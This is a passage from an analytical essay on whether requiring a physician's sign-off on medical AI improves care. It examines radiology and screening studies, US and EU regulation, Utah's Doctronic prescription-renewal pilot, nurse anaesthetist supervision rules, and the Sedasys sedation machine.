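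The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. The number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled over the period, which would give them a reason to look less carefully. Patient deaths did not change, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI improved the workflow without harming patients. That is somewhat reassuring, but many things affect whether a patient dies, so missed clots could easily have increased moderately without a noticeable change in deaths. The hospital could check for such an increase by having other radiologists reread a sample of the scans without the AI. Some radiologists rejected half of what the AI flagged, while others accepted almost everything, so the effect of a rule requiring their review would have depended heavily on which radiologist read a patient's scan.

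Doctors may also lose the skill that a check depends on. AI helps doctors find adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, by marking possible ones during a colonoscopy. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used AI and 40.4 per cent when they did not.

In a 2025 study, also in Sánchez's review, Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI, before and after the centres began using it routinely. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without AI in the three months after.

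Nobody assigned patients at random, so the fall may have other causes. For instance, the centres may have used the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the rest. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for a prompt, a habit that might disappear within days of working without one. If the effect is real, though, it also matters when the software is running. A doctor who has stopped searching for adenomas will not find the ones the AI misses, so *c* falls even though the doctor's qualifications stay the same.

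### What accuracy studies leave out

Researchers usually choose cases that suit a fair test, which tends to leave out unusual patients. Goh and colleagues excluded exceedingly rare diseases, and clinicians had already written up the history, examination and test results for their cases. Such a study does not measure a physician's ability to work out which questions to ask or notice that a patient is hiding something. For this reason, Goh and colleagues said their results did not justify diagnosis by a language model without oversight. Their warning is fair, but it does not show that oversight would help, since a physician could be better at interviewing patients and still make the final diagnosis worse.

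Performance also changes after a study ends. The newer version of the mammography program gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that installed the newer version would be using a program that earlier studies had not tested. An update could also make a program less accurate, and accuracy can fall without an update if the patients or the equipment change.

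A physician who checks one case at a time is badly placed to notice how often a program fails. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors could dismiss the false alerts, but when the program missed a case they had no alert to respond to. The failure became visible only when someone counted errors across thousands of patients, as an audit does.

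Diagnostic accuracy also covers only the first step of care. A correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient if nobody arranges the biopsy or explains the result, and an early diagnosis may lead to treatment that the patient did not need. MASAI followed women for two years after screening, but most of the other studies stopped when the doctor submitted an answer.

### Which diagnoses benefit from a check

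A physician's check is most likely to help when the physician knows something the software does not, or tends to miss different things. Screening mammography is probably such a task, at least for women with high risk scores, because most of them are healthy and the software alone would alarm too many. Experienced readers help by rejecting false alarms. When the AI is unsure about a chest X-ray, a radiologist adds accuracy, but mostly by reading the image independently. Requiring radiologists to look at the AI's answer first would reduce that benefit.

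A physician's check adds little when the physician nearly always agrees with the machine, or when the machine fails in ways that no single case reveals. It also made no measurable difference to GPT-4's scores on written cases, even with a well-designed procedure. For some narrow tasks, nobody has measured the effect of a check. In a trial of 900 people, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist detected 87 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 91 per cent of people without the disease. The trial did not test whether a specialist would have caught any of the remaining 13 per cent of cases.

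A physician's check lowers accuracy when the machine is clearly better and the physician cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. For chest X-rays that the AI was confident were clear, the AI alone did better than radiologists did with its help, and the mammogram experiment suggests the same for inexperienced readers. These experiments were done without real patients, so the size of the loss in a hospital is unknown. They also used older software than hospitals can buy now. As programs improve, the check will probably lower accuracy in more tasks, unless physicians also get better at recognising when the machine is wrong.

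## Who decides that a doctor must sign off?

A hospital whose software reads some X-rays better than its radiologists cannot decide on its own to stop having radiologists read them. In the United States, a federal agency has to clear the software for that use, state law has to allow it, and an insurer has to pay for the software's readings. If a patient is harmed, a jury may decide whether leaving out the doctor was negligent. Any of these can keep a physician involved, but only the federal agency is mainly concerned with how well the software works.

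### Four layers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical software for a stated use. Manufacturers have mostly asked it to clear their programs as aids to a physician, which leaves the diagnosis to the physician. State laws also reserve diagnosing and prescribing for licensed people, and FDA clearance does not license software to do either. Some federal laws add their own requirements. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, for instance, requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

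Whether insurers pay for AI that works alone can matter as much as whether it is permitted. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays physicians a fee for interpreting a scan. It pays nothing for software that reads a scan alone unless a billing code covers it, and the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, maintains the main set of codes. These payment rules may be loosening. In October 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy published a draft bill under which Medicare would test paying for AI that performs a clinical task on its own, as described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

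Liability affects doctors who work with AI as well as hospitals that might replace them. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56 per cent sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 73 per cent did, but this fell to 49 per cent if they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second experiment, about 75 per cent sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, and 53 per cent against one who had also read it beforehand. Mock jurors are not real juries, but a radiologist who heard of these results would have a reason to agree with the AI, which would make the sign-off less useful. The radiologist would also have a reason to read every scan twice, which would make the sign-off more expensive.

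Doctors' organisations lobby to keep these layers, and opponents lobby to remove them. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law for states to copy, would require a supermajority for any rule restricting what AI may do in medicine. The institute says this would base decisions on safety data rather than "professional turf wars", and it promises investors certainty about liability and billing. But even a restriction backed by excellent safety data would need a supermajority. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft submitted to ALEC, an association of state legislators, would recognise AI as a type of healthcare provider.

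European countries divide the decision in a similar way, but among different bodies. Private certification bodies, which governments supervise, approve medical software for the whole EU, while each country decides who may practise medicine and what its health system pays for. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist, but the certificate does not oblige any country to let hospitals use it that way. EU radiation law requires a qualified practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each medical exposure. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. It doesn't require the person overseeing a system to be a doctor or to approve each result, so a human on the loop could be enough.

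### An eye test without an eye doctor

Fairly early, all the American layers allowed one test to be used without a doctor's sign-off. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program for diabetic eye disease, to give a result that no specialist has to interpret. Clinic staff photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. Its trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics, and 819 of them had analysable results. The detection rate was 87 per cent and the clearance rate 91 per cent, above the preset targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent. Medicare gained a billing code for this kind of test in 2021.

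Eye doctors had little reason to oppose the test. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so the software mostly tests people whom a specialist would not have seen. It also sends specialists new patients. Nearly a quarter of the people in the trial had the disease. At the trial's accuracy, a clinic that screened 1,000 similar people would refer about 280 of them, about 70 of whom would not have the disease. The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, was also an eye specialist. The test took over a routine task and left treatment to eye doctors, who are more likely to see treatment as their real work.

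This makes IDx-DR a poor precedent for radiology. The FDA had good evidence and a narrow question, and it might have made the same decision even if every eye doctor had objected. But the case didn't test this, because the decision the evidence supported also served the profession's interest.

### Radiologists and the man who pays them

In June 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the FDA about software that would read images autonomously. They thought the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the software's safety without much more rigorous testing and monitoring. That was sound advice at the time, because programs often did worse in a new hospital than in the one that had supplied their training data. It was also advice that radiologists could be expected to give, since reading images is most of their job.

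The argument became more heated in the spring of 2026, after Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, proposed replacing many radiologists. He suggested letting the software read images first and having radiologists look only at those it flagged as abnormal. Radiologists replied that the software was not ready to work alone and that patients would be hurt.

Both sides have money at stake. Katz's hospitals treat many patients who cannot pay much, and they pay for radiologists, who are among the best-paid doctors. The savings could go to other care, so his motive is not selfish, but it still gives him a reason to believe in the software. Radiologists earn their living from the readings he wants to stop buying.

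Neither side can cite a trial of what Katz proposed, since even in MASAI a radiologist read every mammogram. New York's regulators could not have approved his proposal for breast screening anyway, because federal mammography law would still require a physician to interpret the images.

### Utah waives its own rules

Utah went further than any other state by suspending a requirement for a licensed prescriber in order to collect evidence. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with a company and the relevant regulator to suspend specific state rules for a limited time. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced the state's first such agreement on prescriptions in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

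Doctronic runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors for $39. In the pilot, a Utah resident pays $4 to have the AI consider renewing a prescription that a clinician wrote. The AI checks pharmacy records, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

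Because patients pay the $4 themselves, no insurer had to agree. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

The waiver covers clinicians as well as the software. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* tell patients that a licensed physician's name is on every refill and that the licensing standards for such physicians "are untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement,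 because in the later phases the named physician may not have looked at the prescription. The state has promised not to punish them for that alone, although patients can still sue.

The pilot has three phases, each with less review by physicians.

| Phase | When a physician reviews the renewal | Renewals covered |
|---|---|---|
| One | Before it goes to the pharmacy | The first 250 in each group of drugs |
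| Two | Soon after the AI has issued it | The next 1,000 |
| Three | Only if it falls into a random sample | All later ones |

A physician is in the loop only in phase one. Fortune (2026) reported in January that an AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", though this was still only planned. The state had encouraged the mistake by announcing "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills", while a senator quoted in the same announcement praised the principle of "doctor, not device".

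By the rule of three, if reviewers find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. If they find none in another 1,000, it could still be as high as about one in 400. That rate may be acceptable for an allergy tablet, but not for a blood thinner, where a wrong renewal can cause a fatal bleed.

### The licensing board demands a halt

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on physician licensing, called for the program's immediate suspension in a letter. Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed it. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and new drug interactions. Without this, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

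They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The head of the state's licensing division, which the board advises, had signed it more than two months before the announcement on 6 January, which the board gave as the agreement's date. The letter said that "AI or other financial motivations" had been allowed to override the duty to protect patients.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions, but they did not claim to have asked the board. They denied any financial interest, reminded the board that its role was advisory, and added in a footnote that the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

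The state's main reason for refusing was that a licensed physician still approved every renewal, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". This was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it didn't answer the board's objection to letting AI renew prescriptions alone, because the pilot was meant to make that physician's approval unnecessary.

The state gave a better answer two weeks later, in a memo of 6 May. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared the AI with how renewals happen in practice. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah also lets a pharmacist give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. This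 is how busy doctors handle renewals, whereas the board had described a careful one. The office conceded that there was little precise data on how closely doctors look, so neither description shows how often ordinary renewals go wrong.

The same memo partly supported the board. It acknowledged that a patient's full record matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring it, partly because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But a few paragraphs later, it proposed requiring up-to-date laboratory results before renewals of three drugs on the list: the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards criticised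 the list, so the outside reviewers had evidently missed some things that the boards noticed.

Another problem was that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped many claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals.

### Did doctors agree with the AI 91 or 97 per cent of the time?

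In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which quotes the state's data sheet, gives the physicians' rate of agreement as 91 per cent. Doctronic has publicly given a rate of 97 per cent for the same cases.

The AI recommended renewal for 72 per cent of requests and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician. When it recommended renewal, the first physician approved 91 per cent of the time and asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9 per cent. A second physician reviewed that 9 per cent and thought most of the renewals were fine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians approved in 97 per cent of cases.

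| What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| First physician approved the AI's renewal | 91% |
| First or second physician approved it | 97% |
| Physician agreed that a case the AI passed on needed a doctor | 69% |

The 97 per cent figure overstates physicians' agreement with the AI, because a second physician saw a case only if the first had doubts. A second opinion could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Suppose the second physicians were as strict overall as the first and would also have approved 91 per cent of all the recommended renewals. Since they approved 6 of the 9 doubtful ones in every 100, they would have approved 85 of the other 91. Both physicians would then have approved 85 per cent of the AI's renewals. The fairest single figure is 91 per cent, the first physicians' approval rate.

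On the same assumption, two physicians would agree with each other about 88 per cent of the time. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, which reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. So some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between doctors.

Going by these figures, the physician's check held up roughly nine of every 100 renewals the AI recommended. The second physician also doubted three of those but would have let the other six through. If the second physicians were right, the check is worthwhile as long as an unsafe renewal is more than twice as harmful as a needless query. It usually will be, although a patient who runs out of heart medicine while waiting for an answer may be worse off than one who gets a slightly outdated dose.

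### Agreement is not safety

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June jointly with its Utah chapter. They mainly argued that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not show that the AI is safe to work alone. They wanted to know whether the AI missed important problems or wrongly refused refills, and whether it did so more often for some groups of patients.

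This is a strong objection, because the reviewing physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys, the AI and both physicians could agree on a dangerous renewal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites a critique in JAMA Internal Medicine that found no public sign that the system could see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and that stated, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The reviewers worked for Doctronic and saw the AI's recommendation, so automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate.

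The lack of reported harm is only partly reassuring, because the AI has completed few requests. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic's analysis rated every disagreement as minor-to-moderate risk at most. According to Nonalgorithmic, which draws on an investigation published by the public radio station KUER, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Even if none of those caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in 200. In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern.

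The number of completed renewals is surprisingly low, given that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the first five months. Many people may have given up or failed an identity check before the AI reached a recommendation, and the 72 per cent would then exclude them. This matters because the state hoped the pilot would help people who have trouble getting medicine. The office admitted in its status report that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

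### What the quarrel changed

The board did not get the suspension it sought, but it did set up a working group that meets regularly with the Office of AI Policy and sees new proposals before approval. The state also gathered a wider advisory group of clinicians, researchers and policy experts. Its members include Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who had criticised the agreement as unclear about Doctronic's accountability, and a partner in a venture capital firm. The state also began an independent evaluation of Doctronic's figures, but Nonalgorithmic reports that by November this consisted of ten volunteer clinicians and no official auditor.

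Doctronic's drug list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a sedative used for headaches. A change to the threshold for phase two probably matters more. Under the original agreement, the AI could have moved to phase two after 250 renewals in total. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 renewals and the office's approval. Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by September, so at most two groups could have reached 250, whereas the whole list would have qualified under the old rule. Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months.

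*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state had also approved pilots by Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health, and that two of its largest health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Nolla's AI goes further than Doctronic's because it diagnoses acne from a face scan and prescribes a new treatment. Physicians review the first 100 prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy, the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, and then at least a tenth of later ones each month, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). Those numbers are small, but the AI can choose only from eight creams and similar treatments, and its maker says the side effects are limited to irritated or dry skin.

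Doctronic's first term ran out in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running on 1 December. By then Utah had published a draft law on clinical AI for its 2027 session. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or giving a clinician too many cases to judge properly would not count. By that definition, phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot have no meaningful review. The draft would allow systems without meaningful review only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and would let patients sue whoever controls those systems as they would sue a doctor.

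One clause in the draft would protect clinicians more directly by barring hospitals from making the use of an AI tool a condition of employment. That is sensible while a tool is unproven, but it would also let a doctor refuse one that clearly made fewer mistakes.

### The board and the state under the five tests

Some of the board's concerns were shared by people with no stake in physicians' work, including Mello, a lawyer and policy scholar, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supported the call for suspension. That is a reason not to dismiss the letter as a turf war. Physicians' financial stake in renewals is also mixed. A renewal can lead to a paid visit, but many physicians regard renewals as tiresome paperwork. The state has a stake too, though it is less obvious than the company's. One of the office's official aims is to foster innovation, and it had announced the pilot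 as the first in the country before there were any results.

The state was clearer about what evidence would change its mind. It set a number of reviewed renewals for each phase and revised the drug list and the threshold after criticism, but its benchmarks mostly measure agreement. The board named no result in its letter that would satisfy it. The College of Physicians listed the evidence it wanted, including independent validation, but also required "appropriate physician oversight" of any autonomous system. If that means a physician must approve each renewal, no evidence could be enough to remove the sign-off.

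The board was also asking for a physician more than for a safety check. It wrote, "There is a reason prescription refills require physician authorization", yet three of the signatories were physician assistants, and Utah already lets pharmacists make some refills independently. The letter's safety argument supports requiring someone who knows the drugs and reviews recent test results. A pharmacist with access to the patient's record might do that better than a physician without it. The state's phase one has the same weakness, because it requires physician approval without testing how many bad renewals the physicians catch.

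Nobody has compared the AI's renewals with ordinary ones. Such a comparison would help more than another agreement rate. Outside clinicians could judge a mixture of renewals from Doctronic and ordinary practices against the patients' full records, without knowing the source of each. If doctors approve as many unsafe renewals as the AI does, the board's case for requiring a doctor's approval becomes much weaker. If doctors approve far fewer, the state should not move to phase two.

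Almost all the evidence so far comes from Doctronic, which used its own physicians for the reviews and analysed the disagreements itself. It also has a reason to want the reviews to end, because a $4 fee leaves little to pay a physician. The board offered clinical experience but no data. That experience was useful on specific points, such as flecainide, and much less useful as a general claim that every refill needs a doctor.

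The decision to launch was based on a law that required officials to experiment. There was no safety evidence yet, and physicians' interests did not drive the decision, since nobody had asked their board. In phase one, physicians still had to approve each renewal because the state wanted a safeguard while it collected data. Pressure from the board then made that phase longer. Given what was known by the end of 2026, the longer phase was justified, because a few hundred renewals checked mostly by the company's own doctors are not enough to show that the AI can prescribe alone.

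## What happened where the required person was removed?

Physicians in Utah's Doctronic pilot were still approving every prescription renewal months after it began, so the pilot could not show what happens without them. The effect of removing the physician is easier to study in anaesthesia, because some US states dropped a requirement for a supervising physician in the early 2000s while others kept it.

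### Nurse anaesthetists without a supervising physician

In the United States, both anaesthesiologists, who are physicians, and nurse anaesthetists give anaesthetics. Nurse anaesthetists have a bachelor's degree, at least a year's experience in critical care and a two- or three-year master's degree in anaesthesia. Nurses gave most of the country's anaesthetics for almost 150 years, until physicians entered the field in large numbers in the late twentieth century.

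Medicare used to pay for a nurse's anaesthetic only if a physician supervised. That physician could be the surgeon and did not have to know much about anaesthesia. Surgeons now largely leave anaesthetic decisions to whoever is giving the anaesthetic. In 1997 the agency that runs Medicare proposed leaving the matter to the states, and later said it had found no evidence to support the requirement. Anaesthesiologists objected. The final rule of November 2001 kept the requirement but let governors opt their states out after consulting the state's medical and nursing boards. By 2005 fourteen states, most of them rural, had opted out.

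Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians*, compared the two groups of states using 481,440 hospital stays for surgery from a 5 per cent sample of Medicare patients from 1999 to 2005. They counted deaths in hospital and seven kinds of complication, and adjusted for the patient's age, sex and race and the complexity of the procedure. The table gives the odds of death in the states that opted out, relative to the odds when an anaesthesiologist worked alone in a state that kept the rule (set at 1).

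| Who gave the anaesthetic | Before the state opted out | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse anaesthetist alone | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Anaesthesiologist alone | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Both together | 0.71 | 0.57 |

None of the changes from before to after was statistically significant, and complications hardly changed either. Dulisse and Cromwell recommended that Medicare drop the requirement everywhere.

Dulisse and Cromwell's title is accurate, but their study had little chance of finding harm, because opting out barely changed who gave the anaesthetics. Between 1999 and 2005, the share of operations handled by nurses working alone rose from 17.6 to 22.5 per cent in the opt-out states and from 7 to 12 per cent in the other states, about five points in each group. Dulisse and Cromwell say the policy may explain none of the rise. If the policy didn't change who gave the anaesthetics, it couldn't have changed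 how many patients died, however good or bad the nurses were.

Even a real effect on deaths would have been hard to detect. If the policy had caused the whole five-point rise, and each patient it moved to an unsupervised nurse had become 20 per cent more likely to die, total deaths would have risen by 1 per cent. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent, the 26,876 sampled operations from after the opt-outs would have included about seven extra deaths on top of 670, and chance alone easily moves a total of that size by 25. The results in the table are also imprecise enough that even a fall of a fifth in the odds of death, when nurses and anaesthesiologists worked together, could have been due to chance.

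The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *summary of research studies comparing anesthesia professionals* (2015) gives the physicians' three criticisms of the study. They say that the American Association of Nurse Anesthetists paid for it, that it did not adequately adjust for how sick patients were, and that it is much easier to find no difference between two groups than to find one.

The last of these criticisms is the most serious, for the reasons above. The criticism about how sick the patients were matters when comparing nurses with anaesthesiologists, who took harder cases. Medicare's billing records lacked the usual score for a patient's general health, so Dulisse and Cromwell could judge sickness only by the complexity of the procedure. This criticism matters less when comparing the same states before and after they opted out, unless their patients became healthier or sicker in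 the meantime. The study's funding is a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

But the anaesthesiologists' best criticism, that even a sample this large could not reveal a moderate harm from dropping supervision, would also mean that the study could not reveal a moderate benefit from keeping it. The question remains about as open as Medicare's officials found it in 1997. Physicians' groups in California nevertheless challenged that state's decision to opt out, as KFF Health News' *Study Says Quality Not Hurt When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Doc Guidance* reported.

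In rural hospitals, where two thirds of anaesthetists are nurses, the realistic alternative to an unsupervised nurse is often the same nurse with a surgeon nominally in charge. There is no obvious reason why having the surgeon in charge would save many lives. The opt-outs did not test whether an anaesthesiologist would.

### Nurse practitioners in emergency departments

The physicians have better evidence from emergency medicine. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe. Since 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, has let them practise without a physician's supervision.

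Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, used records from its emergency departments. A simple comparison would mislead, because a department may send its sickest patients to physicians. They therefore relied on differences in who treated a patient that had little to do with the patient's condition. This removes much of the problem in the anaesthesia study, though it is not a randomised trial. Becker's Hospital Review's *Productivity varies between physicians and NPs, economists suggest* reports a sample of 1.1 million cases in 44 departments between 2017 and 2020, treated by 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 physicians.

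Nurse practitioners used more resources on average, and their patients did worse. Stays in the emergency department were 11 per cent longer, and 20 per cent more patients had a preventable hospital admission within 30 days. These figures come from *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, published by the American Medical Association (AMA), which campaigns against letting nurse practitioners work unsupervised. Chan trained as both a physician and an economist and is an investigator at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to the AMA's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*. His medical training is a much weaker reason to doubt the findings than funding from an interested association would be, and the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, has accepted the paper.

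Some organisations disputed the result when it first appeared. One critic quoted in *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* said that hospitals short of nurses should focus on getting the professions to work together, which may be good advice but doesn't rebut the finding.

A better reason for caution is that the estimate rests on only 156 nurse practitioners. A million cases measure each of them fairly well, but are weaker evidence about the profession as a whole because its members differ a lot. The variation within each profession was larger than the gap between the two, so some nurse practitioners outperformed many physicians. The gap also depended on how complex and severe the case was. A hospital that could measure individual performance would therefore do better to use those measurements than job title alone. Few hospitals can, and for the rest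 job title is a crude but informative guide.

Chan and Chen compared nurse practitioners with physicians who treated patients themselves, and the result is good evidence that physicians do this job somewhat better on average. The study did not compare supervised nurse practitioners with unsupervised ones. It also did not measure how many mistakes a physician would catch when signing off a nurse practitioner's decisions, so it doesn't show whether sign-off would make up the difference.

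### A machine that gave sedatives

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed the Sedasys machine so that a nurse directed by a gastroenterologist could give propofol during a colonoscopy or an examination of the stomach, without an anaesthesia professional. Propofol is a fast-acting sedative, and slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing. Its US label reserves it for people trained in general anaesthesia.

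The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes how the machine worked. The doctor and nurse chose a dose rate. The machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then held the chosen rate. It tracked oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It prompted the patient, by voice and vibration, to press a button on a handset, and it limited increases in the dose if the patient did not respond. If the patient's oxygen began to fall, the machine paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If breathing stopped, the machine cut off the drug until a clinician restarted it.

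The company removed the anaesthesiologist in steps. In the first step of two small studies, an anaesthesiologist ran the machine. In the next step, the gastroenterologist's team ran it while an anaesthesiologist stood by. The main trial, in 2007, used no anaesthesiologist. It randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight centres to Sedasys or to the usual sedation, in which a nurse gave an older sedative and an opioid.

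| | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen during colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Low blood oxygen during stomach examination | 12% | 17% |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Sedated more deeply than intended | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The trial's main measure combined how often, how far and for how long patients' oxygen levels fell. Sedasys did significantly better on this measure for colonoscopies but not for stomach examinations. None of its 496 patients died, needed a hospital bed or had any other serious event, but by the rule of three, the true rate of serious events could still be as high as about one in 165.

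The last row, 12 patients against 5, troubled the FDA. That gap would arise by chance roughly one time in ten if the two methods were equally likely to sedate too deeply. The agency was still right to take it seriously, because some of these patients did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder, and a nurse without anaesthesia training might not know how to keep such a patient breathing. The machine may not have been the only cause, since doctors and nurses could order an extra dose by pressing a button, and did so in 77 per cent of colonoscopies. The machine enforced a 90-second wait between extra doses, but if the patient had stopped breathing, it only warned them.

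A larger gap in the trial was that it compared Sedasys with a nurse giving older drugs, rather than with the person the machine was meant to replace, an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist giving propofol. The trial therefore showed that a nurse with the machine did well against a nurse without it, but not whether patients would be safer still with an anaesthesia professional.

### Approval with an anaesthetist down the hall

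In May 2009 the FDA's outside advisers voted 8 to 2 to approve Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted propofol sedation system, with conditions. They wanted special training and someone whose only job was to watch the patient, but did not ask for an anaesthesia professional. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had argued against the machine at the advisers' meeting. In 2010 the FDA rejected the machine against its advisers' recommendation. Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* reports that the society welcomed the decision and had complained of a lack of safety data. The company appealed, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*.

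The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for adults who were healthy or only mildly ill, and required an anaesthesia professional on site to help in an emergency. The agency justified the requirement by saying, correctly, that nobody had tested whether the company's training would prepare nurses to rescue an over-sedated patient. The requirement was also roughly what the anaesthesiologists wanted, but the documents do not show whether their lobbying made a difference.

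The FDA set out what would end the requirement for an anaesthesia professional. In one study of 866 patients, the trained users had to respond to every low-oxygen alarm, and a single confirmed failure would keep the requirement in place. The study had no comparison group, so it would not show whether ordinary sedation teams meet that standard.

A second study would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue one. Two rescues, or one caused by poor training, would mean failure. If the true rate were one in 1,000, about seven rescues would be expected and the chance of fewer than two would be only one in 200, so the test was very unlikely to pass a dangerous machine. It could easily fail a good one, since even at one rescue in 10,000 patients the chance of two or more would be about one in six. That is a reasonable balance when a mistake can kill. Few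 of the human requirements in aviation or medicine have a numerical threshold for dropping them.

Ethicon launched Sedasys in October 2014, and Johnson & Johnson gave it up in March 2016. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* attributes the failure to a lack of demand, and lists anaesthesiologists' opposition and the small number of procedures the machine was allowed to do. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentions poor sales and a wider restructuring of the company's device business. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* also records a recall in May 2015, after cleaning methods outside the instructions damaged the control unit's plastic.

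These explanations overlap. Sedasys could save a clinic money only where an anaesthesia professional would otherwise have given the propofol, and the FDA's condition meant that the clinic still needed one in the building. One professional could perhaps have covered several rooms, but that would have saved less than the machine was designed to save. Clinics that already used a nurse and older drugs would have been paying for faster recovery and better oxygen levels. Opposition from anaesthesiologists may have mattered a good deal, or Sedasys may have had too few potential buyers. Sales in Europe and Canada, which approved it in 2010, would help distinguish between these explanations, because the American society had less influence there.

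### Trains with one person aboard

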